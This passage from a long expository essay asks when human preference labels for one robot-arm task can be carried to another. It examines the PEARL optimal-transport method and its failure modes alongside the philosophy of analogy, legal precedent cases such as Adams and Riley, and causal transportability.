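The next step uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, suggest picturing a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into another pile. The work depends on how much sand moves and how far. That version requires distances between the piles. PEARL uses a variant, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside one pile with the distances inside the other. If two button attempts are far apart, the window attempts matched with them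 should be far apart as well. The best match minimizes

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left|d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\right|^2 \, T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

The attempts at the source task are x₁, x₂ and so on, the attempts at the target task are y₁, y₂ and so on, and d_s and d_t are the distances within each task. T is the transport matrix, and its entry T_ij is the strength of the match between source attempt i and target attempt j. With four attempts at each task, every attempt has a total weight of one quarter, which is divided among its matches. The formula adds a penalty whenever the distance between two source attempts differs from the distance between the target attempts matched to them. A low total means the method has found a structural correspondence, a matching of items in two tasks that preserves the relations among them, whatever the items look like.

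The labels come in only at the last step. Let z be 0 if the first attempt of a pair is better, 1 if the second is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The label for two target attempts is a weighted sum of the source labels:

$$z(y_j,y_{j'}) = \sum_{i}\sum_{i' \neq i} T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\; z(x_i,x_{i'})$$

Suppose there are only two attempts at the button, x₁ and x₂, of which x₁ is better, and two at the window, y₁ and y₂. The matrix gives a weight of 0.4 to x₁ with y₁ and to x₂ with y₂, and 0.1 to each crossed pairing. To compare y₁ with y₂, the formula weights the source pair (x₁, x₂) by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and multiplies that by the pair's label, 0. It weights the reversed pair (x₂, x₁) by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and multiplies that by its label, 1. The sum is 0.01. Comparing y₂ with y₁ gives 0.16. Liu and colleagues then rescale the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and round them to whole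 numbers. The new label for (y₁, y₂) is 0, which means that y₁ is better.

The rounding hides how close the two results were. If the weights were 0.26 and 0.24 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the results would be nearly equal, at about 0.058 and 0.068, but the method would produce the same label.

### Learning from labels that may be wrong

Carried labels contain many errors, and an ordinary reward model is sensitive to them. If someone reverses the label on one pair of attempts, training pushes the scores for that pair in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues therefore had their reward model predict two numbers for each step: an average reward, r̂, and a standard deviation, σ, that represents the model's uncertainty. A random draw from this range is β = r̂ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The model trains on the penalty

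$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat r) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(\beta)\right] + \alpha \max(0,\; \eta - h)$$

CE is the usual penalty for predicting a label badly. The first part of the formula applies it to the average rewards. The second part applies it to random draws, averages the result over five draws, and multiplies it by a small weight, usually 0.1. Noisy draws predict labels poorly, so training on these two parts alone would shrink the uncertainty to zero. The last part prevents this by adding a penalty when h, which measures the width of the range, drops below a chosen level, η.

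This robust training raised the average success rate with carried labels from 71.2 to 78.1 percent. The largest gain was on the door-closing task with labels carried from the button task, where success rose from 59.6 to 78.4 percent. With ordinary training on door closing, the standard deviation across five runs was 49.1 points, so some runs almost always succeeded and others almost always failed. Robust training reduced it to 29.5 points, which is still very large.

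### What PEARL achieved

The team tested ten combinations of tasks, eight from Meta-World and two from Robomimic, a collection of tasks with recordings of human operators controlling the arm. All figures in the table are percentages, and the success rates for carried labels are those achieved with robust training.

| Old task → new task | Carried labels that were correct | Success with carried labels | Success with the new task's own labels | Success with labels from plain similarity |
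|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button → open window | 87.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 44.0 |
| Button → close door | 78.0 | 78.4 | 94.8 | 63.6 |
| Button → open drawer | 76.6 | 84.0 | 96.6 | 18.0 |
| Button → sweep ball into hole | 69.5 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 48.8 |
| Faucet → open window | 87.0 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 21.2 |
| Faucet → close door | 72.0 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 38.8 |
| Faucet → open drawer | 77.0 | 90.8 | 96.6 | 56.4 |
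| Faucet → sweep ball into hole | 68.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Square nut → move can | 70.0 | 34.8 | 35.6 | n/a |
| Square nut → lift cube | 63.2 | 74.4 | 68.8 | n/a |
| Average of all ten | 74.9 | 78.1 | 83.8 | n/a |

On average, about a quarter of the carried labels were wrong, but the arm's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points. On the eight Meta-World combinations, the average success rate was 84.0 percent with labels from matching and 38.1 percent with labels from directly comparing the similarity of attempts across tasks. The relations among attempts evidently carried over much better than the movements themselves.

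Success did not follow label accuracy closely. The cube had the least accurate labels, yet the arm did better with them than with correct ones. Results for the cube varied by about 20 points between runs, so that difference may well be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also measured the similarity of each pair of tasks in two ways and found that label accuracy fell as the tasks grew less alike, with correlations of −0.67 and −0.43. They add that PEARL does worse when the gap is large, as with simulated walking and running. Similarity is a plausible explanation, but the results in the table could also mean that some target tasks are easier to label by this method, whatever the source. Replacing the button with the faucet as the source changed label accuracy by at most 6 points, while changing the target with the source held fixed changed it by up to 18.6 points. Separating the two explanations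 would require testing a wider range of sources, including some that have little in common with the target.

The method compares raw recordings, a limitation that Wang and colleagues focus on. They adapted a version for transfer between different robot bodies, but it lost most of its label accuracy in those transfers.

### What the labels contained

Like the button data, the faucet data consisted of two competent attempts and two random ones, with scripted labels. For Robomimic, the team used the two best recordings and two random ones. Using more source attempts barely changed label accuracy. In a test on two of the combinations, it averaged 81.8 percent with four attempts, 81.3 with eight and 81.8 with sixteen.

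The new task's data also had a simple structure. Before matching, a program sorted the unlabeled attempts into two clusters and drew two attempts from each. Matching therefore mainly meant determining which cluster corresponded to the competent attempts, a much coarser distinction than judging which of two successful attempts was gentler.

The unlabeled attempts at the Meta-World tasks also depended on labels for the new task. Liu and colleagues took them from the practice of another program, which had learned each task with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels. PEARL used the mixture of poor and competent attempts that those labels had helped to produce, though not the labels themselves. On a task with no labels, a developer would need another source of competent attempts, such as the human operators who recorded the Robomimic data.

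### A perfect match with every label reversed

PEARL computes the transport matrix before it uses any labels, so the match does not depend on which attempts were good. An invented example, not from Liu and colleagues, shows how badly this can go wrong.

In the old task, the two good attempts are similar, with a distance of 1 between them. The two bad attempts are 3 apart, since an arm can flail in many ways. Each good attempt is 5 from each bad one. In the new task, the arm jams at the same spot whenever it fails, so the two failures are 1 apart. The two successes reach the goal by different routes and are 3 apart. Each success is 5 from each failure.

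| | Distance in old task | Partner distance, good matched with failures | Partner distance, good matched with successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two good attempts | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the two bad attempts | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Between a good and a bad attempt | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total cost | | 0 | 1 |

If the good attempts pair with the failures, every distance matches and the cost is 0, the lowest possible. If they pair with the successes, as they should, two distances differ by 2. Each mismatch contributes 2² × ¼ × ¼ = 0.25, and the formula counts every pair in both orders, so the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The wrong match therefore scores best by PEARL's measure, and a developer who checked the cost would see a perfect score. The label formula then ranks each failure above each success, reversing all four comparisons between the groups.

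If the two attempts in every group instead lie 2 apart in both tasks, both matches have zero mismatch, and the distances give no reason to choose between them. The solver that Liu and colleagues used starts from a matrix whose entries are all equal, and in an exact tie it would stay at that matrix. Every pair of new attempts would then get the same value, so the method would produce no usable preference.

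The accuracy figures show that complete reversal was not typical in the experiments, presumably because competent attempts at these tasks resemble one another more than random ones do. But an average of 75 percent could still include some complete reversals. PEARL labels the new attempts in batches of four, and a single wrong match can reverse most of the labels in a batch. Robust training may help if only some batches are affected, because the correct labels from the others can outweigh the reversed ones, but it offers no protection if a whole task is reversed, because the wrong labels then all agree with one another.

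A few real labels for the new task could show whether the carried labels are right, depending on how the developer uses them. Liu and colleagues mixed 5 to 20 correct labels with carried ones, for a total of 100. On the window task, every mixture led to more success than 100 correct labels did with ordinary training, but most of the carried labels for that task were already right. If every carried label were reversed, mixing five correct labels with ninety-five wrong ones would do little to change the training, but comparing even one correct label with the carried label for the same pair would expose the error.

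## When does a resemblance between tasks justify carrying a judgment over?

A developer who applies labels from a button task to a window task is relying on a resemblance between them. Both tasks involve moving something with a robot arm, and both take less than an hour, but almost any two tasks have similarities like these.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, an essay from the early 1970s that also appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argued that counting shared properties can't show how alike two things are, because every pair of things shares the same number. He treated a property as the class of all things that have it. Suppose the world contains only a button, a window and a faucet. The button and the window belong together to exactly two classes,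 one containing just the two of them and one containing all three. Every other pair also shares exactly two classes. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Nobody counts such artificial properties in practice. Goodman argued that which properties are important enough to count depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport counter, a bystander may group suitcases by shape or color, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about their destination and owner. Once somebody names the property that matters, the word "similar" adds nothing. Saying that two suitcases are similar in weighing 20 kilos just means that each weighs 20 kilos.

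Even if every two tasks in a group share a feature, the whole group may share none. Goodman imagined three disks, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color appears on all three. Likewise, a developer who pools labels from tasks involving a button, a window and a drawer might find a good reason to link each pair of tasks, even though people applied no single standard to all three.

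### A floating inn

In *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), Judge O'Brien of New York's Court of Appeals had to decide which of two resemblances counted. In 1889, Adams was traveling from New York to Albany on one of the company's steamers, on his way to Minnesota. He locked his cabin door, fastened the windows and went to bed, leaving $160 in his clothes. Somebody stole it, apparently by reaching through the window. A jury found that Adams had not been careless and that the sum was reasonable for his trip. The remaining question was whether the company had to repay him without proof that it had been careless.

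The law already made innkeepers repay guests' stolen money without proof of negligence, but railroads had to repay passengers robbed in sleeping cars only if the passengers could show negligence. The steamboat seems to share more features with the train than with the inn, since steamboats and trains both carry ticket holders overnight to a destination. O'Brien nevertheless called the steamer "for all practical purposes, a floating inn" and ruled for Adams.

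He reached this result by asking why innkeepers were liable. The common law had made them insurers of their guests' belongings as a matter of public policy, because guests have to place extraordinary confidence in them and the arrangement creates a great temptation to fraud and theft. Although a steamboat's rooms move, a passenger pays for a private one for the same reasons as a guest at an inn, and the company has the same opportunities to rob him.

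| | Inn | Steamboat cabin | Sleeping-car berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes people to a destination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private room that locks | Yes | Yes | No |
| One business takes entire charge of the traveler | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traveler can expect safety from thieves | Yes | Yes | Less |
| Owner pays without proof of negligence | Yes | The question | No |

The reasoning has a weak spot. A thief, or a dishonest porter, can reach into an open berth more easily than into a locked cabin, so the danger of theft would seem to support strict liability for sleeping cars at least as well. What separates the two is the traveler's confidence. O'Brien wrote that a passenger in an open berth neither has a right to expect the same security nor in fact expects it, while one who retires to a locked cabin should be able to rely on the company. A judge who gave more weight to the danger could have drawn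 the line elsewhere. And in 1872 the federal District Court in Maine, in *The John Brooks*, had required only reasonable precautions of steamboat owners. (The passenger in that case had not used both the lock and the bolt on his door, so he might have lost anyway.)

Besides drawing the analogy, O'Brien noted that a carrier already had to pay for lost baggage, including a reasonable sum of money in a trunk. He saw little reason to treat money in a passenger's clothes differently.

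According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent, two cases are analogous only in relation to a legal issue. Knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. The reason for a decision can also keep it from extending to a new case, however similar the two cases look. English law does not accept duress as a defense to murder, supposedly because deliberate killing is unique. That reason would not support denying the defense to someone who disabled a victim under threat.

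Whether a label carries over also depends on why people chose it. If they preferred one button press because the arm didn't slam into the panel, then the force of contact is what to compare at the window. If they preferred it because that particular panel had a crack, the label may not apply to windows at all.

### What philosophers require of an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews philosophers' attempts to state in general terms when an analogy supports its conclusion. The most useful vocabulary comes from a 1966 book by Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science. She called likenesses between two domains horizontal relations, and connections within one domain vertical relations. For example, a cabin and a room at an inn both have locks, which is a horizontal relation, while the connection between a guest's confidence and the innkeeper's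 liability is a vertical one.

Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the features the two domains share must be causally connected, in the source, to the feature someone wants to carry over. She also required some observable likeness, and no known difference in anything essential to the causal connection. Her causal condition is partly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its color and crooked path, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too. His guess was good even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. In a legal decision or a preference label, the vertical relation is a reason rather than a physical cause, but it also connects the facts to the result.

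The psychologist Dedre Gentner put more emphasis on structure. Her theory, first published in 1983, holds that people prefer analogies that match a connected system of relations over ones that match isolated facts. "Innkeepers are liable *because* guests must trust them" connects two relations, so it counts for more than the fact that both businesses have beds. Experiments support this as an account of how people think, but it fails as a test of whether an analogy is good. Two relations can match in structure without supporting an inference. "Has the same color as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one color gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. An additional match can also weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that Mars might have supported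 life. Present-day Mars is frozen too, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold works against life, so the warmer Mars is more likely to have supported it.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, agrees that people have to evaluate an inference after making the match. The inference must not contradict what they know about the target, and if they have a goal, it should bear on that goal. She also reports evidence that the first analogies to come to mind are often not the best. In a 2015 experiment, people had to argue for a course of action in situations that paralleled popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent used the film in their argument when the situation looked like it on the surface, but only 30 percent did when surface similarity was low. Developers who pick a source task because it looks like the target may well have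 the same bias.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy and treats his own theory sympathetically there, starts from the vertical relations. He requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. He also requires potential for generalization, meaning some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target and no critical difference that would prevent it.

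In Bartha's example, we know that the square has the largest area among rectangles with a fixed perimeter. Does the cube likewise have the largest volume among boxes with a fixed surface area? Bartha would take a proof about the square and check whether everything it uses has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles. One such proof relies on the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three positive numbers. A box has three different faces whose areas have a fixed sum, and the product of those areas is the square of the volume. So the proof carries over, and the cube has the largest volume.

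People can rarely complete the argument so neatly, and Bartha claims only that passing his test makes an analogy's conclusion plausible enough to investigate. An unchecked label from another task should have about the same status.

### Determination rules

Two computer scientists asked for something stronger. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), wanted to know when an analogy guarantees its conclusion. They wrote the usual argument as follows, where S is the source, T is the target, P is what they share and Q is what someone wants to carry over:

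$$P(S) \wedge Q(S), \quad P(T) \;\;\therefore\;\; Q(T)$$

Bob and John both own 1982 Mustangs of the same type. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is red. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so the degree of similarity can't explain why only the first inference is reasonable.

An obvious repair is to add the premise that everything with P also has Q. But anyone who knew that all such Mustangs are worth $3,500 would have no need to look at John's. Davies and Russell wanted a premise that would justify the conclusion and still leave the source something to contribute. Their answer is the determination rule:

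$$\big(\forall x\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x)\big) \;\vee\; \big(\forall x\; P(x) \Rightarrow \neg Q(x)\big)$$

In words, either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has it. Someone can know this without knowing which half is true, and looking at the source tells her which. When the properties can take many values, such as prices or languages, the rule becomes

$$\forall x, y \quad F(x) = F(y) \Rightarrow G(x) = G(y)$$

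so that any two things that agree on F also agree on G.

Davies and Russell illustrate this with a program that must infer what language Jack speaks. Jack is a British man, six feet tall. The program also has records of Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height who speaks Italian, and Jill, a shorter British woman who speaks English. Jack has more in common with Giuseppe. But the program has the rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss), so it ignores sex and height, matches Jack to Jill by nationality, and answers "English".

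The rule can be applied to preference labels, though Davies and Russell were not writing about them. Let x be a pair of attempts at some task. Let P(x) mean that the first attempt reached its goal and the second didn't, and let Q(x) mean that a person judged the first attempt better. Let S be a pair of attempts at the button for which P(S) and Q(S) are both true, and let T be a pair at the window for which P(T) is true. If P determines Q across both tasks, the label on S rules out the possibility that people prefer failures, so the first attempt in T is better.

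Now let P mean that the first attempt was faster. The pairs at the button and the window may share this feature too. But if people like speed at the button and dislike it near fragile glass, some pairs with P have Q and others don't. Both halves of the rule are then false, so the button label doesn't justify a label at the window, however many other features match. By this standard, a shared P supports carrying over the judgment Q only if P determines Q.

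The rule also explains why color was so misleading in the experiment with large and small cubes. Within the picking task alone, color determines the label as reliably as size does. Across picking and placing, only size does, because the winning color switches between the two tasks. A rule that names a winning color for each task would make the task's name part of P, and a new task can't share that name.

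Davies and Russell include "case description determines legal outcome" among their examples. That may well be true if the description is complete, but then no new case will match it. A less detailed description matches more cases but is less likely to determine their outcomes.

Human labels will rarely satisfy a strict rule, because people disagree and make mistakes. Davies proposed a statistical counterpart, uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988). A developer could estimate something like this by measuring how often two comparisons that share P receive the same label. If people choose the successful attempt 90 percent of the time, two such labels will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50 percent for coin flips. But she can't use a figure calculated from the button alone to draw conclusions about windows. She needs labels from several tasks,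 and must still assume that the next task is like them.

A more recent article, *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, objects that Davies and Russell turn analogy into pure deduction. The objection in the encyclopedia's entry on analogy seems more serious. It is that establishing the rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. He had no rule that the shape of a mouse's tail determines whether a drug relieves pain. Davies and Russell left open how a system should acquire its rules. But writing down the rule that a transfer depends on is useful even if nobody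 can prove it, because people can then argue about it or collect labels to test it.

### Does the analogy do any work?

If a court needs to know the reason for a decision before it can tell which resemblance counts, it is unclear what the analogy adds. Larry Alexander, Emily Sherwin and the judge Richard Posner have argued that a rule or policy settles such cases, rather than the analogy. Schauer explains the argument with a 1970s dispute over the American Nazi Party's plan to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. The party's lawyers compared the marchers to the civil rights demonstrators of the 1960s, whom the US Supreme Court had protected. In those earlier cases, the Court had said that a group could not be restricted because its views were unpopular. On the skeptics' account, that rule decided the Skokie case, and the comparison with civil rights marchers only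 illustrated it.

Suppose instead that the Court had protected the earlier marchers without saying why. The judges would then have had to decide for themselves whether the similarities between the two groups mattered more than the obvious differences. They would have decided on grounds of policy or principle, as with any new question. The skeptics' main complaint is that talk of analogy is not candid, because it suggests that a resemblance forced the result when the judges in fact chose a rule.

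The best-known defenders of analogy agree with the skeptics that resemblance alone does not decide cases. Cass Sunstein grounds analogies in the principles that explain and justify a body of past decisions. Scott Brewer grounds them in the reasons for the earlier decision and, as Rigoni (2014) notes in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, requires a rationale that warrants the analogy. In defending analogy, Sunstein argues, in part, that people are often more confident about particular judgments than about any theory that would account for them. The two sides disagree mainly about when a general rule or principle enters the reasoning. The skeptics think a judge needs a rule before she can pick out the likeness that matters, while the defenders think she can see the likeness first and work out the rule afterward, if at all.

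Schauer uses the steamboat to illustrate the second view. The judges may have seen that the boat was more like a hotel than a train without having a rule in mind. The written opinion gives the skeptics some support, since O'Brien stated the policy behind innkeepers' liability before making the comparison. But judges write opinions after deciding, so the order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of which thought came first. Schauer expects that settling the matter will require help from cognitive scientists.

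Alexander also objects to Sunstein's version because some past decisions are wrong, so a principle that fits all of them will be somewhat wrong too. He asks why a court shouldn't decide the new case on its merits instead. The usual answer is that an imperfect principle can still carry some weight within a legal system, and that following analogies makes courts more predictable. That answer is reasonable for a court but less reassuring for someone training a robot, because a standard that fits mistaken labels will carry their mistakes into the new task.

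Rigoni argues that the skeptics' objections apply at least as much to rules. Words can have many meanings, just as cases can resemble each other in many ways, and a judge who reads a rule in an old opinion has to choose one meaning. He also compares judging similarity to catching a fly ball, which a person could do well without being able to explain how.

The defenders are probably right that people can recognize a good analogy before they can explain it. But a judge who does this already knows a lot about inns, thieves and what travelers expect when they lock a door, so her success is not evidence that a program without that knowledge could do the same.

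### Relations without reasons

The method that matched attempts at a button with attempts at a window uses very little knowledge of this kind, because it works only from the distances between attempts at the same task. In Hesse's terms, these distances are vertical relations, but they are neither causes nor reasons. Two attempts at a window may be far apart because one cracked the glass or because one approached from the left, and the distance does not distinguish these cases.

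In a 2008 criticism of Gentner's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Dirk Schlimm pointed out that mathematical domains often contain many objects and few relations. When each domain has only one relation, it is trivial to preserve the structure perfectly, and several different matchings may do so, which leaves no structural basis for choosing among them. Recorded attempts by a robot arm are much the same, because there are many attempts and only distance relates them. This is how a perfect match could reverse every label in the invented example of the jammed arm.

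Yet about three quarters of the carried labels in the real experiments were correct, most likely because an unstated determination rule happened to hold across the tasks. Under this rule, if one attempt comes from a tightly grouped set and the other from a scattered one, that difference determines which is better in the same way for both tasks. If the rule holds, the button labels show that the tight group is the good one, and this can properly be carried to the window. With the jammed arm, the tight group was good in one task and bad in the other, so the rule was false and the labels came out backward.

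To apply Bartha's two requirements, a developer can ask why good attempts at the button should be tightly grouped, and whether the explanation also holds for the window. Perhaps a competent controller repeats a movement that works, while a random one moves differently each time. If so, she has reason to expect grouping to identify good attempts on tasks with one good route, but to doubt it where there are several good routes or one very common way to fail. Grouping may have no connection with a preference such as gentleness, since a controller can be consistently rough.

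Measuring distances only in the respect that people cared about, such as the force of contact, can still match the wrong attempts, because a distance has no direction. Suppose people preferred gentle attempts, and two attempts at the button used forces of 2 and 8 newtons while two at the window used 3 and 9. The distance is 6 in each task, so pairing the gentle press with the rough attempt at the window preserves it. The distances don't show that people preferred less force. A developer who knows that, and has grounds to think it holds for windows as well, can compare the forces at the window directly without matching the attempts.

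## Which differences should block the transfer?

Even when two tasks closely resemble each other, a developer has to decide which differences should stop human judgments on one from governing the other. Some differences must block the transfer, or a robot taught to favor speed in a warehouse would also favor it in a nursery. But not every difference can, because any two tasks differ somehow and no judgment would ever transfer. Courts face the same choice whenever a lawyer argues that a precedent doesn't fit, and they have a fairly definite test for it.

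### Follow or distinguish

A court whose case falls within the ratio of a binding decision must either follow the decision or distinguish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The new, narrower ruling must keep every fact in the old ratio, and it must still produce the old result when applied to the old case.

In the trust example, if a court lets the second recipient keep the property because he relied on it to his disadvantage, its ruling must still include the three old facts: he received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying. The first recipient never relied on the property, so under this ruling she would still have to give it back.

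These limits don't restrict a court very much. Suppose the first case concerned money and a third case concerns land. A judge who dislikes the first decision could satisfy both limits by ruling that recipients of trust land may keep it. But the difference must not imply that the precedent was wrong, so Lamond wants the difference to make the case against the old result stronger than it was on the old facts alone. Borrowing against the property plausibly does this, since taking the property back could now leave the recipient worse off than if he had never received it. The fact that the property is land doesn't, unless something about land strengthens a recipient's claim.

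A difference can meet this requirement if the reason for the old decision doesn't apply to the new facts, or if it does apply but another reason outweighs it. The second recipient's case is an example of the latter. The old reason applies to him because he too got something for nothing from a trustee who had no right to give it away.

Lamond's requirement wasn't written for preference labels, but it is useful for catching excuses to ignore them. Suppose people preferred slow, gentle button presses to quick, rough ones, and a developer who wants a fast robot argues that these labels shouldn't apply to windows because slow robots waste time. Slow button presses also wasted time, and people preferred them anyway. Her real objection is that the labelers were wrong, which may be true but isn't specific to windows.

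The developer does have more freedom than a court bound by a precedent, because button labels usually apply to a window only by analogy. A court may refuse to extend a decision because it finds the reasons unpersuasive. Under an old common-law doctrine, a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century people increasingly found the doctrine archaic and objectionable, and Lamond notes that no one suggested extending it to unmarried couples who lived together. The developer can likewise decline to extend a standard she thinks is bad, as long as she gives that as her reason.

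### The phone in the pocket

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether police may search the data on an arrested person's phone without a warrant. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2014), police in California stopped David Riley, found that he was driving on a suspended license, and discovered concealed, loaded guns in his car. They arrested him, and an officer searched his smartphone and found messages and videos suggesting that he had taken part in a shooting a few weeks earlier. Prosecutors charged him over the shooting.

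Two earlier decisions seemed to favor the police. *Chimel v. California* (1969) allowed officers to search an arrested person and the area within his reach, to keep him from grabbing a weapon or destroying evidence. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), an officer had arrested a man for driving without a valid license and found heroin in a crumpled cigarette pack in his coat. The Court upheld the search, holding that officers may search an arrested person no matter how unlikely they are to find a weapon or evidence in that particular arrest.

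Robinson therefore could not win by showing that his own pockets posed no danger, because the rule covered a whole category of searches and its reasons did not have to apply to each one. Riley also needed an argument about a category, and the Court accepted one about digital data.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the two reasons from *Chimel* in turn. Data can't hurt an officer or help a prisoner escape. Police may still check the phone for physical threats, such as a razor blade hidden under the case, but after that, the Court wrote, the data "can endanger no one". A prisoner also can't delete files from a phone that the police are holding. The government replied that an accomplice might erase the phone remotely, or that it might lock and encrypt itself. The Court thought officers could usually prevent remote erasure by switching the phone off or putting it in a bag that blocks radio signals,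 and it left them free to search without a warrant in an emergency.

The Court also weighed the intrusion. Looking inside a cigarette pack reveals very little, while a phone may hold years of messages, photographs and location records. So the old reasons for allowing a search had little force, and there was a much stronger reason against it. The Court held unanimously that police must generally get a warrant.

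This ruling fits the legal test well. It keeps the facts of *Robinson*, a lawful arrest and an item found on the person, and adds that the police want to search digital data. It leaves the search of the cigarette pack lawful and doesn't suggest that *Robinson* was a mistake. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that it would "decline to extend" *Robinson*, which is how courts describe rejecting an analogy, but it also conceded that a mechanical application of *Robinson* might well support the search. The Court distinguished *Robinson* if the ratio of that case covered everything in a prisoner's pockets, and refused to extend it if the ratio covered only physical objects.

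The argument that the old reasons were absent is less secure than the argument about privacy. *Robinson* had described the reasons for such searches as "the need to disarm and to discover evidence", and Riley's phone was full of evidence. Following *Chimel*, the Court read the second reason as a need to stop the arrested person from destroying evidence. Justice Alito agreed with the result, but he doubted that the old rule rested mainly on officers' safety and the preservation of evidence. He relied instead on the amount of personal information in a phone, which he thought called for a new balance between privacy and law enforcement. A judge who reads an old reason broadly will find it missing less often, and will need a stronger new consideration to reach the same result.

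### Differences that a calculation can correct

Scientists have a similar problem when they run an experiment in one place and want to use the result in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that the literature consisted mostly of warnings about what could go wrong and rarely stated when a result does carry over. They wrote that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They set out to state the assumptions that let a result carry over, a property they called transportability.

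Suppose a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment affects each age group, and the population of New York is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here y is the outcome, z is an age group, and do(x) means that researchers assign treatment x rather than letting people choose it. The star marks New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

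To show when such a formula is valid, Pearl and Bareinboim use a selection diagram. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The researcher then adds a square, marked S, pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. In this example, a square points to age but none points to the outcome, because the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond the same way in both cities. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the remaining task as deciding "whether commonalities override differences".

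Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the question and two answers a labeler sees as the treatment, and the preference she reports as the outcome. They don't use selection diagrams, but an invented example shows how the diagrams can be combined with their approach.

People watch a robot arm make a fast and a slow attempt at moving objects, then choose the one they prefer. Ninety percent prefer the fast attempt when the objects are sturdy, compared with 20 percent when they are fragile. The new task involves many more fragile objects.

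| | Sturdy objects | Fragile objects | People who prefer the fast attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% |
| New task | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% |

The majority switches sides even though nobody's preferences have changed. Carrying over "people prefer fast" would therefore be wrong, but a developer who recorded fragility can correct for the difference without asking anyone anything new.

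Suppose that the new task also takes place beside a sleeping baby. Because noise matters, only 50 percent of people prefer the fast attempt with sturdy objects, and only 10 percent prefer it with fragile ones. The true figure is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 percent, but the formula still gives 41 percent. In the diagram, a square now points directly to the person's choice. Reweighting the old labels can't correct the error, because they contain no information about how people choose near a baby. In a medical study, researchers might still learn the answer by observing patients in the new city, if no hidden factor affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. A developer with no labels for the new task can't do the same, because there are no outcomes to observe.

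Some differences need no correction. If the old task differed only in showing people fast attempts more often, the square for that difference points only to the treatment, and Pearl and Bareinboim prove that such a square can be ignored. The transfer depends only on how people choose once they see a given pair.

The data may not show where a square belongs. In another of their examples, researchers record language skill instead of age, and skill differs between the cities. Skill has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, but it depends on age, which nobody measured. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if the cities differ only in the age at which people acquire the skill, but it needs adjusting if the two populations differ in age. Both explanations can fit the same data, so the researchers have to know something about how people acquire the skill.

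Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, go beyond a yes or no on transfer. They calculate an interval that contains the true answer for the new population, as long as its mechanisms differ from the old ones by no more than a stated amount. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also derives bounds on the reward of individual actions by combining data from several earlier environments. A much simpler calculation of this kind works for the robot. If each group's preference for speed can differ from the old figure by at most 5 percentage points, the total for the new task lies between 36 and 46 percent, so most people still prefer the slow attempt. If the groups can differ by 10 points, the range is 31 to 51 percent, and the old labels no longer show which attempt most people prefer. The size of a difference can therefore matter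 as much as where it occurs, but someone still has to justify the limit of 5 or 10 points.

### What the old labels have to contain

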